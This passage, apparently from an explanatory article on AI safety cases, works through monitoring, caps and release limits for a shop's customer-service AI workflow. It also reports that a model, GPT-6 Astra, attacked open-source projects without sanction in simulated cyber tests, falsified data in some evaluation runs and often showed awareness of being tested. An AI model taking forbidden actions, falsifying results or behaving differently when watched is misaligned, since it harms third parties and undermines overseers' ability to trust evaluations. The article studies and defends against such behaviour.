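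The reviewers found that the case didn't define "severe harm" or say whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools and memory. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also disputed the assumption that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, with no concealment.

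The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked such stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the same claim about real use. They had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on release or written it as research. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

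Feakins and colleagues object to how AI developers use safety cases. In older industries, engineers build the safety case from the start of design and maintain it until they retire the system. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only one check on those decisions. Many AI safety cases instead argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", where a safety case serves only to approve a decision already made.

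Language models make such documents easier to produce. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI-written material can look coherent even if nobody involved understands it. The paper proposes that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The researchers devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. The shop could start by asking the head of customer service what would happen if the profile tool could reach the payee accounts table.

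### Two ways to describe the same model

The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how differently people can report on one model. On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra "is better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", meaning that it acts more as its developers intend.

Some of the evidence is good. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra more often showed awareness that it was being tested, in 9.6% of runs against 2.8% for Sol, but it still received fewer flags when OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed this awareness.

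These results support a claim about coding tasks at OpenAI, but "better aligned" is not limited to those tasks. OpenAI states in the system card that the simulation is less useful for judging outside use. On September 9, the company added several caveats to the card but left the headline claim unchanged. In one caveat, OpenAI warns that a test in which Astra never attacked a forbidden target "does not establish" that the model would respect every limit in real use.

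The outside evaluators in the same card are more careful. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it seemed to have internet access. Astra carried out malicious actions, such as attacks on open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI says it tested a small range of behaviours and doesn't know to what extent Astra acted this way because it suspected a simulation.

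Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But Apollo had three days to test the model, and Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction.

On September 28, AISI reported that Astra made unsanctioned attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Someone told only that Astra was "better aligned" would have had no reason to expect this, but the more specific claim, "about half as many serious flags on our staff's coding tasks," would have made it clear that results on other tasks might differ.

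### Releasing the workflow within limits

The shop can use its list of doubts to decide how to release the workflow. Because real requests may differ from the tested ones, the workflow starts with a random 5% of live requests, about 2,500 a month, and clerks handle the rest. Only about 50 of the 2,500 will press for a prohibited action, so it would take six months of live use to see as many such requests as the 300 trials covered.

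A spending cap helps even with faults that nobody foresaw. Suppose the workflow normally pays about $5,000 a day in refunds at this stage. If the payment service blocks anything above $8,000 a day unless a manager approves it, no fault in the model can cost more than $8,000 a day in refunds without that approval. The cap doesn't stop the workflow from revealing an address, so any reply that contains one could require a clerk's approval before it is sent.

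Human approval also has weaknesses. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case list time pressure, too many alerts and a tendency to trust the machine. The shop can slip a few wrong replies into the queue each week and count how many the clerks catch.

### A monitoring limit

The shop should set its limits for live use before release, for the same reason it fixed its thresholds before testing. For prohibited actions, the limit is one. A script compares the payee accounts before and after every request, because a random sample of 200 would include only about four that press for a prohibited action.

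To catch ordinary mistakes, a clerk checks 200 of the workflow's requests, chosen at random, each week against the pass conditions from the tests. At two minutes each, this takes less than seven hours. The workflow failed 6% of its normal trials, so the clerk should find about 12 failures. The shop stops the workflow if the clerk finds 23 or more.

| True failure rate | Chance of a stop in one week | Chance of a stop within four weeks |
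|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% |
| 12% | 62% | 98% |
| 15% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

A workflow that is as good as it looked in the tests has about an 11% chance of a false stop in a year. A limit of 21 failures would let the shop notice a decline sooner, but would raise that chance to about 39%.

The table also shows why the limited release matters. If the failure rate rises to 15%, the workflow makes about 90 mistakes in a week at 5% of the volume and about 1,700 at full volume.

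The plan has to name who stops the workflow, send its claims to the staff queue, and list what the shop will check before a restart. Stopping doesn't undo earlier harm. Barrett and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot maker that uses an AI system to write code. Withdrawing the system leaves its code in robots already sold. The shop likewise can't recall an address it has revealed, so it should keep a list of affected customers to warn.

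### Changes that void the result

The sound statement expires early if the shop changes the workflow. A new model version voids all the results. A new tool that issues gift cards requires new payment, adversarial and prohibited-action trials, and a review of the safety case, because its argument depends on the list of tools. If the shop opens the workflow to business customers, even without changing the code, the September sample no longer represents the people who use it.

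AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before 2025, gives similar reasons for retesting, such as new tools, further training in a specialist field, and the ability to read longer inputs. It also lists developments outside the organisation, including newly discovered ways around safeguards. The shop's 40 campaigns may be out of date as soon as somebody publishes a new kind of attack, so the shop needs a person who follows such news and can order new campaigns.

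Running the full test matrix after every small edit would be expensive, so the shop can decide beforehand which edits, such as a corrected spelling in a reply template, need only part of it. When nobody is sure whether part is enough, running the full matrix is safer.

### Objections to stating the doubts

Caveats may go unread. Samadi argues, using the system card for GPT-4o, that a label spreads more easily than its qualification. OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness "Medium" in the card, but explained that the model only "marginally" crossed into that category with its written messages and that its voice was low risk.

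The shop can put the most important limits in the first sentence and have software enforce them. If the payment service rejects the workflow's payments after December 31, the expiry date takes effect even if nobody remembers it. Software can also keep the workflow out of untested areas, for example by sending claims from business customers straight to staff.

A written list of doubts might help someone who sues the shop, especially if the shop recorded a serious doubt and did nothing about it. But a customer who lost money could also quote a written claim that the system was "proven safe". How courts would treat either document depends on the country and the case, so the shop should ask a lawyer. It should also record what it did about each doubt, or who accepted the doubt and why. The reviewers of DeepMind's case expect this for any doubt that remains in a safety-critical system. They also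 accept that a developer may keep some details confidential if it says that further evidence exists and explains that evidence's role in the argument.

These rules still allow a workflow to be released, because a sound claim can leave some doubt, and the present process is uncertain too. If clerks now mishandle 8% of requests, a workflow that probably fails on 6% may be worth releasing within limits, even though its rate could be as high as 8.8%. The decision is harder when a harm can't be contained by a cap or repaired with money. If the shop can't stop the workflow from giving a customer's address to a violent former partner, it should leave replies about addresses to its staff and let the workflow handle the rest.
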